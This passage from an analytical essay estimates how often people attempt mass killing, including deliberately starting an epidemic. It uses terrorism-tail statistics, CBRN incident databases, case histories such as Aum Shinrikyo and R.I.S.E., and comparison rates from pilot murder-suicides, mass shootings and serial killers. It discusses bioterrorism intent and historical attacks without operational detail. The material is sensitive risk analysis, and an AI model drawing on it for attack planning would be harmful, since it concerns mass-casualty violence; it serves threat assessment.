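| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Their headline range of 11 to 35 percent covers only the central estimates in this table. The estimate from the GTD was 53 percent, with an interval from 12 to 85 percent. For attacks in developed countries alone, the estimate was 3 percent using the cut-off from the procedure and 22.5 percent when the researchers fixed the cut-off at ten deaths.

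In 2009 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had already estimated the chance at 23 percent for 1968 to 2006, using a power law that covered every deadly attack. Clauset and Woodard repeated the calculation with corrected inputs and got 18 percent. They considered this too low because the power law predicts that 4 percent of deadly attacks kill at least ten people, when 7.5 percent actually do.

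They also forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 between 2012 and 2021. Depending on the curve, the chance was 19 to 46 percent if the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, 4 to 12 percent with 400 a year, and 64 to 94 percent with 10,000 a year.

No attack of that size occurred in those ten years. In the middle scenario, the probability of this outcome was 54 percent under the power law and 81 percent under the log-normal. This result favours the log-normal by only 1.5 to 1, which is too little to choose between them.

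A power law keeps the same shape above any higher cut-off, so recent counts of large attacks allow a rough update. With *α* = 2.4, about 1 percent of attacks that kill more than 100 people would kill 2,749 or more. The Institute for Economics & Peace counts five attacks above 100 deaths in 2024 and one in 2025, which implies that the chance of at least one attack killing 2,749 or more was about 5 percent in 2024 and 1 percent in 2025. At three attacks above 100 deaths a year, the chance over a decade would be 25 percent. This calculation applies an old exponent to a different database, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

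### Objections to the estimate

Of the several comments the journal published alongside the study, Mohler (2013) raised the most serious statistical objection. He looked at explosives, the weapon type with the highest estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack, and found that the power law fitted the 40 to 50 deadliest bombings poorly. The procedure for choosing the cut-off gives these attacks little weight because they are a small part of the tail. When Mohler let the curve bend at 80 deaths, the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack with explosives fell from 37 percent to about 4 percent.

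He also asked whether the curve was physically plausible. With *α* = 2.4, there is a 1 percent chance that the deadliest of 994 attacks kills roughly 37,000 or more people. If guns and knives cannot kill that many, the same curve should not describe every kind of attack.

Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the confidence intervals on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. In two of their six tests, the intervals for the chance of a catastrophic attack contained the true value only 64 and 71 percent of the time, instead of the intended 90 percent.

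Others questioned whether attacks over forty years could come from a single unchanging process. Gill observed that terrorism had declined in Western Europe after groups such as the Provisional IRA faded, while it had grown in India and parts of the former Soviet Union. White (2013) warned that past rates can mislead forecasters, using assassinations of US presidents as an example. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecaster then would have predicted none in the next forty years, but assassins killed three by 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous forty years would have expected five in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

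In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), Clauset and Woodard defended the power law as the only one of the curves with a published explanation of how terrorism might produce it. They warned that a more flexible curve, such as Mohler's, may fit chance patterns in a small sample. They also acknowledged that statisticians have no settled way to compare models with different cut-offs, since changing the cut-off changes the data.

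Mohler seems right that the fit matters most among the largest attacks, and Clauset and Woodard are right that about forty bombings are too few to establish a different curve. The conclusion that 9/11 was not a freak event holds up against most of the criticism, but the probability is much less certain than the 11 to 35 percent range suggests.

### Deaths as evidence of willingness

The number of deaths in an attack depends on the attackers' skill, the police and luck as well as on intent, so even a perfect estimate of how often large attacks happen would not show how many people want to commit them. On 21 July 2005, four men tried to bomb London's transport network, two weeks after similar bombs had killed 52 people. The main charges failed to explode and nobody died, so a database that measures attacks only by deaths would score this one the same as the burning of an empty building.

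Police stop other attempts before they happen, and they stop a larger share from some groups than from others. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that security services foiled 97 percent of plots involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, compared with 68 percent of plots involving only adults. Teenagers could therefore be as willing as adults to kill and still cause far fewer deaths.

A simple model by Clauset and colleagues shows how a power law could arise with little reference to motive. Suppose the number of people a plot could kill grows exponentially as the attackers plan, at a rate *g*. Meanwhile, plots end at a steady rate *s*, because the police arrest the plotters or the plotters give up. Few plots last long enough to become very deadly, and the result is a power law with *α* = 1 + *s*/*g*. (The paper defines the two rates the other way round, apparently by mistake, since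 faster-growing plots would then produce fewer large attacks.)

In this model, an exponent of 2.4 means that *s* is 1.4 times *g*. Willingness affects the exponent only through plotters giving up, which the model does not separate from arrests. If better tools doubled *g*, the exponent would fall to 1.7. The same 994 attacks would then include about 19 as large as 9/11, instead of 0.4, even though nobody had become more willing to kill. The model is too simple for prediction, but it shows that the tail can change without a change in what attackers want.

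The 994 attacks that killed at least ten people come to 25 a year. The world population averaged about five billion in that period, so the rate was 0.005 attacks per million people per year. This is a reasonable estimate of how often such attacks succeeded, but it has large errors in both directions as a measure of how many people were willing to kill on that scale. It omits everyone who failed, includes people who killed more than they intended, and counts an armed group with hundreds of members once per attack.

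### Extending the curve to millions of deaths

If the same formula held for catastrophes, *x*/*x_min* would be 100,000 for an attack that kills a million people, and each attack in the tail would have a one in ten million chance of being that deadly. With 994 such attacks every forty years, an attack this deadly would happen about once in 400,000 years.

That result depends heavily on which attacks the analyst chooses. Clauset and colleagues also fitted a power law to the 19 chemical and biological attacks in their data, counting injuries as well as deaths, and got an exponent of 1.5. With that exponent, the chance of at least one attack with a million casualties over the same period is about 2 percent, nearly 200 times higher. The 2 percent is not credible either, because it comes from very few attacks and the researchers say the casualty figure for the largest, the sarin attack in Tokyo,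 is too high.

A million deaths is about 2,000 times the toll of the Sinjar bombings, the largest attack left in the RAND-MIPT data once Clauset and Woodard had removed 9/11. Extending the curve that far assumes that whatever produces attacks with 10 or 500 deaths also produces attacks with a million. There is little reason to believe this. A bomber who wants to kill more people needs more explosives or a bigger crowd, whereas deaths from a deliberately released contagious disease depend mainly on how it spreads and how well governments respond. The curve could be much too low for contagious diseases. It is probably too high for guns and bombs, since it has no upper limit and gives a tiny probability even to an attack that kills more people than are alive.

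The same curve fits the data whether large attacks are rare because few attackers want to commit them or because few are able to. If difficulty is the only limit, attackers who now kill ten people might kill a million once that became easy, and the world could see 25 such attempts a year. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need evidence of what attackers intended, including those who failed.

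## Counting documented attempts at mass death

Forecasters use a closer reference class than terrorism as a whole, made up of people and groups who sought chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or who said they wanted mass death. They do this because someone who tries to obtain nerve gas or a pathogen usually attracts more scrutiny than someone who buys a gun. Police, courts and researchers ask what it was for, so their files contain better evidence of intent than a death toll does. Many people who sought CBRN weapons had modest aims, though, and some who wanted mass death never sought one.

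### Two collections of cases

START keeps a database of CBRN events involving violent non-state actors. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events from 1990 to 2024, 284 of them attacks or attempted attacks. The rest are mostly plots that the plotters abandoned or the police stopped, which the GTD would omit. START uses only public sources and includes an event only if there are signs of an ideological motive. It puts purely criminal cases in a separate, much smaller database.

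The 593 events average 17 a year, or about 0.0025 per million people worldwide. This rate measures interest in unusual weapons and is a poor measure of mass murder. Chemicals were involved in 77 percent of the events and biological agents in 22 percent. About half of the biological events involved toxins, which are poisons that cannot spread from person to person. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during insurgencies, in which fighters often used crude chemical weapons for military purposes. Binder argues that researchers have wrongly treated such attacks as terrorism for decades.

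The attacks killed at least 546 people in total over 35 years, about as many as the truck bombs in Sinjar killed in one day. Binder reports that 65 attacks, or 31.3 percent, caused deaths, but 65 out of 284 is 23 percent. One of these figures must be wrong, though either way most attacks killed nobody.

The events are also far from independent, because a few decisions by a few leaders produced much of the total. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, accounts for a surge in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq for another in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, for a third from 2014 to 2017. In 1998 the Chinese government reported 22 events by a single group.

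Leaving out criminals also has a drawback for forecasters who worry about lone attackers. START's companion database of individuals, which includes criminals, lists 12 people who each carried out a plot that killed five or more. Together they killed 203 people. All 12 had criminal motives, so a count of only ideological events would exclude them.

Seth Carus, a researcher at the US National Defense University, did include criminals in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998), a working paper he revised until 2001. He looked for every case since 1900 in which someone used, threatened to use, acquired or showed interest in a biological agent. He left out suicides and cases that involved only chemicals. He treated a case as confirmed if an official source verified it or two apparently independent sources reported it, although one source was enough for an anthrax hoax.

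Most definitions of terrorism require an aim to intimidate. Carus dropped that requirement because it would exclude groups that want mass death for its own sake, so his collection is unusually relevant here.

He researched 269 allegations and confirmed 180, not counting covert operations by governments. Only 27 of the 180 involved terrorists:

| What the terrorists did | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
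| Made a threat or staged a hoax | 13 |
| Showed interest only | 6 |
| Acquired an agent but did not use it | 3 |
| Acquired an agent and used or tried to use it | 5 |

Only one of the 27 is known to have harmed anyone. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, gave 751 people food poisoning to keep voters away from a local election, but nobody died.

Carus's evidence covers a century, but his paper doesn't give a single count of how many of the 27 aimed at mass murder. He writes that at least two groups clearly did. His table of objectives lists four terrorist cases and no criminal ones under mass murder, but gives the total as three.

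Carus also warns that he must have missed some cases. Investigators needed a year to find evidence that the Oregon outbreak was deliberate, and the Japanese police learned of Aum's biological program only after the cult had attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. Nearly all his sources were in English. He notes that with so few cases, even a handful more could change the results a good deal.

### Whom the attackers meant to kill

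Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a group that wanted mass death and worked hard to cause it. It had about 10,000 members, at least $300 million and several trained scientists. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker 1999) lists its aims as fulfilling an apocalyptic prophecy, eliminating enemies, stopping a court ruling and seizing control of Japan. These motives are mixed, and governing Japan would have required leaving some of its people alive. Aum's researchers also tried to produce an antitoxin, which suggests they meant to protect at least the group's own members.

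Tucker counts at least ten attempts by the cult to spread biological agents, all of which failed. The cult's chemical attacks killed at least 20 people and injured more than 1,000. Nothing suggests that the leaders had second thoughts, and the program ended only when the police broke up the cult in 1995.

We know less about whether Aum wanted a contagious weapon. In 1992 its leader, Shoko Asahara, took 40 followers to Zaire, apparently to look for the Ebola virus, but Carus could not establish whether they found any. The biological agents the cult tried to use, anthrax and botulinum toxin, do not spread from person to person. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* rightly calls the cult a key data point because there are so few cases. However, few other groups have had its money or scientists.

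Two Chicago college students, Steven Pera and Allen Schwander, aged 18 and 19, created R.I.S.E. The police arrested them in January 1972. According to Tucker, they wanted to kill most of humanity to save nature and then restart the species with a chosen few. They later narrowed the target to five states around Chicago. Carus repeats a prosecutor's very different account, in which R.I.S.E. was a white racist organization that hoped to found a master race. The journalist Brendan Koerner writes on his blog that Schwander wanted sixteen members, in eight couples, to repopulate the planet.

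All three accounts agree that the founders intended a small group to survive, and they had begun to immunize recruits. The founders were ready to accept almost everyone else's death, but when two of the seven or eight members understood the plan, those two went to the police, who arrested the founders two days later. R.I.S.E. could count as one group, two willing people or eight members, but a count of eight would include at least two people who were plainly unwilling.

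Al-Qaeda and Islamic State have killed far more people than either, and al-Qaeda was starting an anthrax program in Afghanistan when the American invasion of 2001 ended it. Yet both groups directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread, as the previous section described. Torres argues that destroying the world would defeat Islamic State's purpose, which is to rule the Middle East. This is a good reason to doubt that it would try to cause human extinction, but it doesn't rule out an attack that kills a million people outside the Middle East.

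Caution about difficult plans may also have played a part. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda's leaders were at first sceptical of using several aircraft on 11 September because the plan was large and complex. They went ahead anyway, so early reluctance is weak evidence of what a group will eventually do. He also cites research finding that the COVID-19 pandemic did not seem to make either group more interested in biological weapons.

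Plots linked to Islamic State suggest that some attackers care more about killing than about which weapon they use. In Sydney in 2017, a cell dropped a plan for a chemical attack, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, and returned to the chemical plan when that failed, before police arrested its members. Of 32 CBRN plots in START's database that the plotters are known to have abandoned, at least 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. Counting only CBRN attempts would mistake these changes of weapon for a loss of willingness to kill.

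Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, appears in neither collection. He killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995, hoping to bring down industrial society, and stopped when the FBI arrested him. Torres thinks that someone with his views would want civilization to collapse without humanity dying out, and might therefore prefer a pathogen that killed a large part of the population. Some of Righetti's sources also suggest that Kaczynski might have pursued a virus if he had had access to modern biology. This is plausible, since he did not limit himself to victims he had picked out. In 1979 one of his bombs went off in the cargo hold of a passenger flight and forced an emergency landing. But there is no public evidence that he ever sought a biological weapon, so including him would add a hypothetical attempt to the count.

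Bruce Ivins's motive is uncertain. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*, he acted alone in sending the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and sickened 17. An earlier department statement reported that an anthrax vaccine he was working on was failing at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters* summarizes the official theory that Ivins feared the government would end the vaccine program he had devoted his career to, and that the attacks revived it.

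Ivins died before any trial. His lawyer said there was no evidence against him, and Rush Holt, the congressman for the area where the letters were mailed, doubted that the FBI's case would have stood up in court. If the official theory is right, Ivins needed to cause alarm, not thousands of deaths. His case would then show that a highly capable scientist can be willing to kill with a biological agent, but not that one wanted mass death.

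### Would they have chosen an epidemic?

None of these actors caused an epidemic, and for most of them it was never a realistic option. Righetti therefore asks whether each actor would have pursued an epidemic weapon if one had been feasible. He counts only people who would have made a serious effort for at least a month. This excludes people who merely tell a pollster that a pandemic would be good for the planet, and those who would do no more than press a button to start one.

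Rose Hadshar assembled a list of organizations that had sought CBRN weapons and judged each of them against this question. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones:

- R.I.S.E.
- al-Qaeda
- Islamic State
- the World Islamic Front for Fighting Jews and Christians
- the Aryan Republican Army
- a set of unnamed Christian millenarian groups

After considering how many of the people involved had a science degree, she arrived at about 2.5 expected cases between 1970 and 2024. Righetti divides this by his estimate of 21 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering:

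21 million people × 54 years ÷ 2.5 cases = 454 million person-years per case

He rounds this to 1 in 450 million, or 0.0022 per million person-years.

The estimate of 2.5 cases depends mostly on the probability assigned to each possible case. If Aum counts as one, the other six must add up to 1.5, an average probability of 25 percent each. The average would be 46 percent if Hadshar first reduced the total for all seven by a third to account for people without a degree. Counting Aum alone gives 1 in 1.1 billion, while counting all seven gives 1 in 160 million. This sevenfold difference comes entirely from judgments about what people would have decided in situations they never faced.

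I would put less weight on some of the six than on others. R.I.S.E. intended to cause mass death but had little ability to do so. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State had more ability, but they seem to have preferred weapons that do not spread. They are also not fully separate cases, because Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq. The World Islamic Front has almost the same name as a coalition that Osama bin Laden announced in 1998, so al-Qaeda may be on the list twice.

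Units are a problem here too, because Hadshar counted organizations rather than people. If five scientists in Aum worked willingly on its biological program, that one case represents five willing people. The cases also come from several continents, and the world has many more science graduates than the 21 million in the denominator, so a worldwide count would lower the rate. But there were fewer graduates in 1970 than there are now, so holding the number constant makes the rate too low.

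Righetti treats 1 in 450 million as a minimum rate because Hadshar's list leaves out plots that never became public. He calls it an "upper bound", apparently meaning that 450 million is too large. He also makes two other estimates from past cases.

Righetti's first calculation uses START's database, where he finds 13 attempts since 1993 to obtain biological agents other than toxins. If half involved people with a degree, the rate is 6.5 cases in 630 million person-years, or about 1 per 100 million person-years. Binder's percentages imply roughly 65 such events since 1990, so Righetti probably used a narrower filter. Using all 65 in the same formula would give 1 per 19 million. In his main text, Righetti equates two cases in thirty years with two per 200 million person-years. With 21 million people, it would be two per 630 million, about a third of that rate.

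For the other estimate, Righetti starts with 15 people whom Torres has studied for signs of a wish to kill everyone. He accepts only three as close matches: Kaczynski, Aum's chief biologist Seiichi Endo, and Eric Harris, one of the Columbine school shooters. He then adds Ivins. From these four cases, he guesses that between 0.5 and 3 science graduates per twenty years would pursue an epidemic, or between 1 in 840 million and 1 in 140 million. Only Endo worked for an organization on Hadshar's list, so the two approaches reach similar rates from largely different cases. Their agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because both depend on the same kind of guess about what people would have done.

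### How little one or two cases can tell us

Even if everyone agreed on the coding and counted exactly one case, the true rate would be very uncertain, because chance could have made the count unusually low or high. If cases occur independently at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and we can calculate which rates are compatible with the count.

For one observed case, the upper 95 percent limit is the expected number *μ* that gives a 2.5 percent chance of seeing one case or none. Solving e^−μ(1 + μ) = 0.025 gives *μ* = 5.57. The lower limit is the expected number that gives a 2.5 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Solving 1 − e^−μ = 0.025 gives *μ* = 0.025. The table lists the exact limits for zero, one and two cases, with the corresponding rates based on Righetti's 1.134 billion person-years.

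| Cases observed | 95% interval for the expected number | Rate per million person-years | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 0 | 0 to 0.0033 |
| 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 | 0.0009 | 0.00002 to 0.0049 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 0.0018 | 0.0002 to 0.0064 |

(The first section used a limit of 3 for zero cases because it put the whole 5 percent chance of error on one side.)

With Aum as the only case, the rate could be anywhere from 1 in 45 billion to 1 in 200 million, a range of more than 200 to 1. A second case would narrow the range to about 30 to 1, mostly by raising the lower limit. The upper limits for zero, one and two cases differ only by a factor of two, so whether Aum counts matters little to a forecaster concerned with the worst plausible rate.

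Waiting for more data will not help much, because at an annual rate of 1 in 450 million, a population of 21 million science graduates would produce one case every 21 years. The intervals also leave out uncertainty about how cases were coded, how many stayed secret, and which denominator to use, so a realistic range is wider than the table suggests.

### Few who want it, or few who thought it possible

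As with terrorist attacks in general, such a short list could mean that few people wanted to kill on this scale or that few thought it could work.

A good deal of evidence supports the view that few non-state actors want to cause mass death. *Biological warfare and bioterrorism* observes that few terrorists have considered biological agents and fewer still have seriously tried to develop them. The last biological attack or attempt in START's database that involved anything other than a toxin was in 2011. The number of CBRN events has generally fallen since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. Even groups that killed thousands mostly looked for weapons whose effects they could contain.

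Past forecasts of CBRN terrorism were too pessimistic. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), prominent politicians and scholars predicted after Aum's attacks that a mass-casualty CBRN attack would occur within five or ten years. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50 percent. Because an attack requires both will and ability, the forecasters may have overestimated either one.

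Carus thinks practical obstacles restrained terrorists more than moral ones, since guns and bombs are easier to use and kill enough people for most purposes. He found abundant evidence that some people wanted mass casualties but could not carry out their plans. He also gives the example of the Rajneeshees, who rejected the bacterium that causes typhoid because an outbreak would have drawn too much attention; moral objections played little part in the decision.

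He also argues that moral barriers must be fragile because so many groups have considered biological weapons. This is less convincing, because in 19 of his 27 confirmed terrorist cases the group went no further than interest, a threat or a hoax, and making a threat takes little effort. The difficulty of biological attacks does explain some cases well, including R.I.S.E. and Aum's long run of failures. It explains al-Qaeda and Islamic State less well, because a group held back only by difficulty would have no reason to avoid contagious agents in particular. The explanation probably differs by type of actor. Groups with a population to govern have reasons for restraint that would remain even if technology made attacks easier, while small cults and individuals have fewer such reasons.

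The best test would be to look at people who already had the skills. Righetti puts the number of people with a doctorate in laboratory biology at about 150,000. If that number had been constant since 1970, they would have contributed 8.1 million person-years. Even if none of them tried to start an epidemic in those 54 years, the true rate could be as high as one attempt every 15 years. This is because the upper limit for zero observed cases is 3.7, which gives a rate of 0.46 per million person-years, about 200 times the rate from Hadshar's coding. Endo, who had done research in genetic engineering at Kyoto University, could arguably count as one case, which would raise the limit to 0.69 per million person-years.

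## Rates of other killings as upper and lower bounds

Crimes that people already have the means to commit are better evidence of willingness to kill than a count of failed chemical plots. Most American adults can buy a gun, and every airline pilot could kill everyone on board by crashing the plane.

Righetti calculates rates for four other kinds of violence and asks whether attempts to start an epidemic are more or less common. He takes his counts from Wikipedia and two researchers, Duwe for mass shootings and Aamodt for serial killers.

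| Crime | Cases | Person-years | Rate per million | One case per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder-suicide by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 6 | 333,000 pilots × 54 years | 0.33 | 3 million |
| US mass shootings, 1976–2018 | 845 | 250 million adults × 42 years | 0.080 | 12 million |
| US mass shootings in public, 1976–2018 | 158 | 250 million adults × 42 years | 0.015 | 66 million |
| US serial killers, 1980s | 768 | 250 million adults × 10 years | 0.31 | 3 million |
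| US serial killers, early 2010s | 117 | 250 million adults × 10 years | 0.047 | 21 million |
| Plots against US presidents since 1945 | 32 | 175 million adults × 75 years | 0.0024 | 410 million |

A comparison crime bounds the rate of epidemic attempts through a simple identity:

rate of epidemic attempts = rate of the comparison crime × epidemic attempts per comparison crime

If the last term is below one, the comparison rate is a ceiling. Righetti judges it to be below one tenth for pilots, mass shooters and serial killers, though not for presidential plots. (He calls these figures "lower bounds", again meaning the X in a rate of 1 in X.)

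The rate of another crime is a certain upper bound only if everyone who would start an epidemic would also commit that crime, and there is no reason to think so. A member of a doomsday cult might be willing to start an epidemic but never shoot up a shopping centre. The bound therefore depends on a judgement about which motive is more common. It also applies only to people like those in the denominator, which is an important limit when the rate comes from pilots.

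### Airline pilots who crash on purpose

Righetti's rate of 1 case per 3 million pilot-years comes from six cases in 18 million pilot-years. *Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft*, a systematic review by Kenedi and colleagues (2016), also found six airline pilots who had apparently tried to kill themselves and their passengers. The review searched medical and aviation records up to April 2015. The six crashes killed 572 people. But the review classifies three of the six as only "probable", and several later crashes might belong on the list.

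| Flight | Year | Deaths | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Air Lines 350 | 1982 | 24 | Established. A court found the captain not guilty by reason of insanity |
| Royal Air Maroc 630 | 1994 | 44 | Probable |
| SilkAir 185 | 1997 | 104 | Probable. US investigators suspected the captain, but Indonesia's could not determine a cause |
| EgyptAir 990 | 1999 | 217 | Probable. US investigators blamed the relief first officer's control inputs, but Egypt's blamed a mechanical fault |
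| LAM Mozambique 470 | 2013 | 33 | Established |
| Malaysia Airlines 370 | 2014 | 239 | Unexplained. Nobody has recovered the flight recorders |
| Germanwings 9525 | 2015 | 150 | Established |
| China Eastern 5735 | 2022 | 132 | Suspected |
| Air India 171 | 2025 | 260 | Unresolved |

The evidence on China Eastern grew stronger in May 2026, when the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released flight recorder data. Regan (2026) reports in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* that both engines' fuel switches moved to the cut-off position while the aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet, and nobody moved them back. A former crash investigator told CNA, in *US report into China Eastern crash suggests fuel cut, cockpit struggle*, that the control wheel's back-and-forth movements looked like a struggle. The crash remains a suspected case because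 China has not published a final report.

The fuel switches of the Air India aircraft also moved to cut-off, seconds after take-off. The preliminary report did not establish why. Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026) reported that the inquiry was nearly finished. This evidence is not enough to count the crash as a murder-suicide.

For the period to 2024, counting only the three established cases gives a rate of 1 in 6 million. Adding Malaysia Airlines and China Eastern to the original six gives 1 in 2.2 million. Chance adds about as much uncertainty as the choice of which cases to count, since the 95 percent interval for six cases runs from 1 in 8 million to 1 in 1.4 million.

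Righetti's denominator is probably too large, because it applies a 2020 estimate of the number of pilots to every year since 1970, and air travel grew a great deal in that time. Kenedi and colleagues cite 18 million commercial flights in 1998 and more than 36.5 million in 2014. If the average number of pilots was half the 2020 figure, six cases would give a rate of 1 in 1.5 million.

Some cases may also have gone unrecognized. The review describes its counts as a minimum, because the NTSB seems to call a crash a suicide only when the evidence is overwhelming. In one set of 37 crashes that the agency attributed to suicide, 51 percent of the pilots had left a note, compared with 15 to 38 percent of people who kill themselves in general, so investigators may be missing pilots who leave no note. This is probably a bigger problem for small private aircraft, which make up most of the pilot suicides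 in the review, than for airliners with two flight recorders.

Even at 1 in 3 million, the rate is slightly above Hadshar's rate for all terrorist attacks in the West, and more than 60 times the worldwide rate of terrorist attacks that kill at least ten people. Each of the six pilots killed at least 24 people. These figures are some of the best evidence that lack of means, as well as lack of will, keeps mass killing rare in the general population.

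### What the pilots wanted

The motives, however, had little in common with a wish for mass death. Kenedi and colleagues list mental illness, bereavement, money trouble, conflict at work and failing relationships, some only as possibilities. They deliberately excluded political and religious terrorism. All the victims in the six airline cases were on board, and none of the pilots aimed at a crowded place on the ground, where an airliner could have killed more people.

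Most pilots who kill themselves with an aircraft don't kill anyone else. The review found 65 pilots who killed only themselves and 13 who killed or tried to kill others, counting private and stolen aircraft as well as airliners. Suicidal thoughts are far more common than either. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, a review of research on depression in airline pilots, cites a survey in which 4.1 percent of pilots reported thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead in the previous two weeks. If that holds for all 333,000 pilots, about 13,700 have such thoughts at any time. One pilot deliberately crashes an airliner about every nine years, which is roughly one in 120,000 of those with such thoughts per year.

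Deliberately crashing a plane also takes only minutes, and a pilot needs no new skill or equipment and can decide on the day, whereas Righetti's definition of willingness to cause an epidemic requires at least a month of serious effort. An epidemic would also kill far more people, and kill them far from the attacker. It therefore seems safe to treat the rate at which pilots deliberately crash planes as an upper bound on the rate at which they would try to cause an epidemic.

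For people in general, it is less clear whether the pilot rate is an upper or lower bound. Airlines and regulators screen pilots for mental illness and drug use, and pilots have a career to lose. They also rarely work alone. In five of the six cases the pilot seems to have waited for the other pilot to leave the cockpit, and in the sixth, over Tokyo Bay, two crew members fought the captain for the controls and 147 people survived. Other pilots may have wanted to crash a plane but never had the chance. If unscreened people had the same power and nobody beside them, more than 1 in 3 million a year might use it. So the pilot rate probably underestimates how many people would kill a hundred strangers if it were easy, and overestimates how many would work for months to kill a hundred thousand.

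An incident that fits none of this occurred on 30 September 2026, when the co-pilot of a flydubai flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv attacked the captain with an axe. Another pilot, a crew member and passengers overpowered him. According to The Tribune's *UAE Attorney-General says flydubai co-pilot planned suicide attack on Tel Aviv airport* (2026), prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates allege that he meant to crash the plane into the passenger terminal at Tel Aviv airport and cause as many casualties as possible. They trace his radicalization to 2017 and report that he confessed to choosing a career in aviation partly for this purpose. He had used two earlier flights to study the route, and the airline's checks had found nothing. No court has yet tested this account.

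If it is true, and if he is the only airline pilot since 1970 to have tried such a thing, the rate of attempts with mass-casualty intent is 1 in 19 million pilot-years, with a 95 percent interval from 1 in 750 million to 1 in 3 million. The central estimate is about 24 times the rate that Righetti derives from Hadshar's list of groups that sought unconventional weapons. But a man who became a pilot in order to attack does not show how willing ordinary pilots are. When people who want to kill seek out the means, they will be more common among those who have the means than in the population they came from. The same could happen in biology if people study it in order to carry out an attack.

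### Mass shootings

Mass shootings have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The denominator is nearly the whole adult population of a country where guns are easy to get, so the rate needs no correction for screening, and 158 public shootings are enough to make chance a minor problem. But a gunman usually kills far fewer people than an airline pilot can.

Many of the 845 shootings are probably weak evidence of willingness to kill strangers. Kenedi and colleagues cite a study of 408 American murder-suicides in which only 10 percent had a victim outside the killer's family. They distinguish these killings from "pseudo-commando" attacks, in which someone picks a crowded public place to kill as many people as possible, usually strangers. Pseudo-commando attacks match mass-casualty intent much more closely, so 1 in 66 million is a better comparison than 1 in 12 million.

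Righetti again uses a recent population for the whole period. The average number of American adults between 1976 and 2018 was closer to 200 million than 250 million, which would raise the rate for public shootings to about 1 in 53 million. Looking outside the United States changes the rate much more. Righetti cites a finding by Duwe and colleagues that the American rate is four to six times that of the rest of the world. If the ratio applies to public shootings, the rate elsewhere is between 1 in 260 million and 1 in 400 million.

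Either Americans are several times more willing to commit such murders, or many people elsewhere would do so if they could get a gun as easily. To the extent that the second explanation is right, the foreign rate is too low to be an upper bound on willingness because, like the terrorism record, it leaves out people who are willing to kill but lack the means. The American rate is safer to use, but it is an upper bound only assuming that fewer people want to kill without limit than want to kill a crowd. It is closer to a lower bound on how many people would kill a crowd if they had the means, since some would-be gunmen lose their nerve and police catch others.

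### Serial killers and presidential plots

Serial killers are a useful comparison because some kill in secret for years, which shows the patience that Amodei conceded most disturbed people may lack. In Righetti's source, a serial killer is someone who murders on at least two separate occasions. Their average IQ was 94.5, slightly below the American average of 98 that Righetti gives, so this patience does not require unusually high intelligence.

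Righetti's rates for serial killers need correcting. He describes 768 and 117 as average numbers of serial killers but must be treating them as totals for a decade, because 768 a year among 250 million adults would be 1 in 330,000, which is higher than the rate he gives. The whole American population was below 250 million in the 1980s, and only about 170 million were adults, so the peak rate was 1 in 2.2 million. The later total comes from a 2016 source, so it can't cover a full decade. If it covers 2010 to 2015, the rate is 1 in 13 million instead of 1 in 21 million. Even that may be too low, since the police need time to connect two murders and identify the killer.

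Serial killers usually choose their victims one at a time and may have no interest in mass death, so the rate of serial killing is only a weak upper bound on the rate of epidemic attempts. At most a few adults per ten million begin a long, secret series of murders, for any reason, and are later caught. Someone planning an epidemic would need the same persistence and a much rarer aim.

The rate of plots against presidents is a poor upper or lower bound. It does include failures, since only two of the 32 plots since 1945 injured the president, so the rate of 1 in 410 million measures attempts. (For the same 32 plots, Righetti's main text gives a rate about 30 times higher.) But an attack is hard to carry out because the president is one of the best-guarded people in the world, and this must deter many who would otherwise try. Plotters also usually want to harm one person rather than many, though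 the two aims occasionally overlap. In 1974, Samuel Byck tried to hijack an airliner and crash it into the White House to kill Richard Nixon.

Righetti suspects that epidemic terrorism is rarer than plots to kill a sitting president, but he isn't sure that it is ten times rarer, because wanting to kill a sitting president is itself so specific. He treats the rate of these plots as close to a best guess for epidemic terrorism. But there is little reason to expect the two rates to be similar, because hatred of a particular politician and hatred of people in general have different causes, and the reasons a guarded president is hard to reach have nothing to do with biology.

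### Is an epidemic attempt ten times rarer?

Righetti "imagines" epidemic terrorism to be much rarer than the other crimes, but he does not calculate the factor of ten. The direction, at least, is easy to defend, because killings become rarer as they become larger and less personal. The United States has 5 to 8 homicides a year per 100,000 people, several thousand times the rate of public mass shootings. About a fifth of all mass shootings are public, and about a sixth of people who use an aircraft to kill themselves also kill others.

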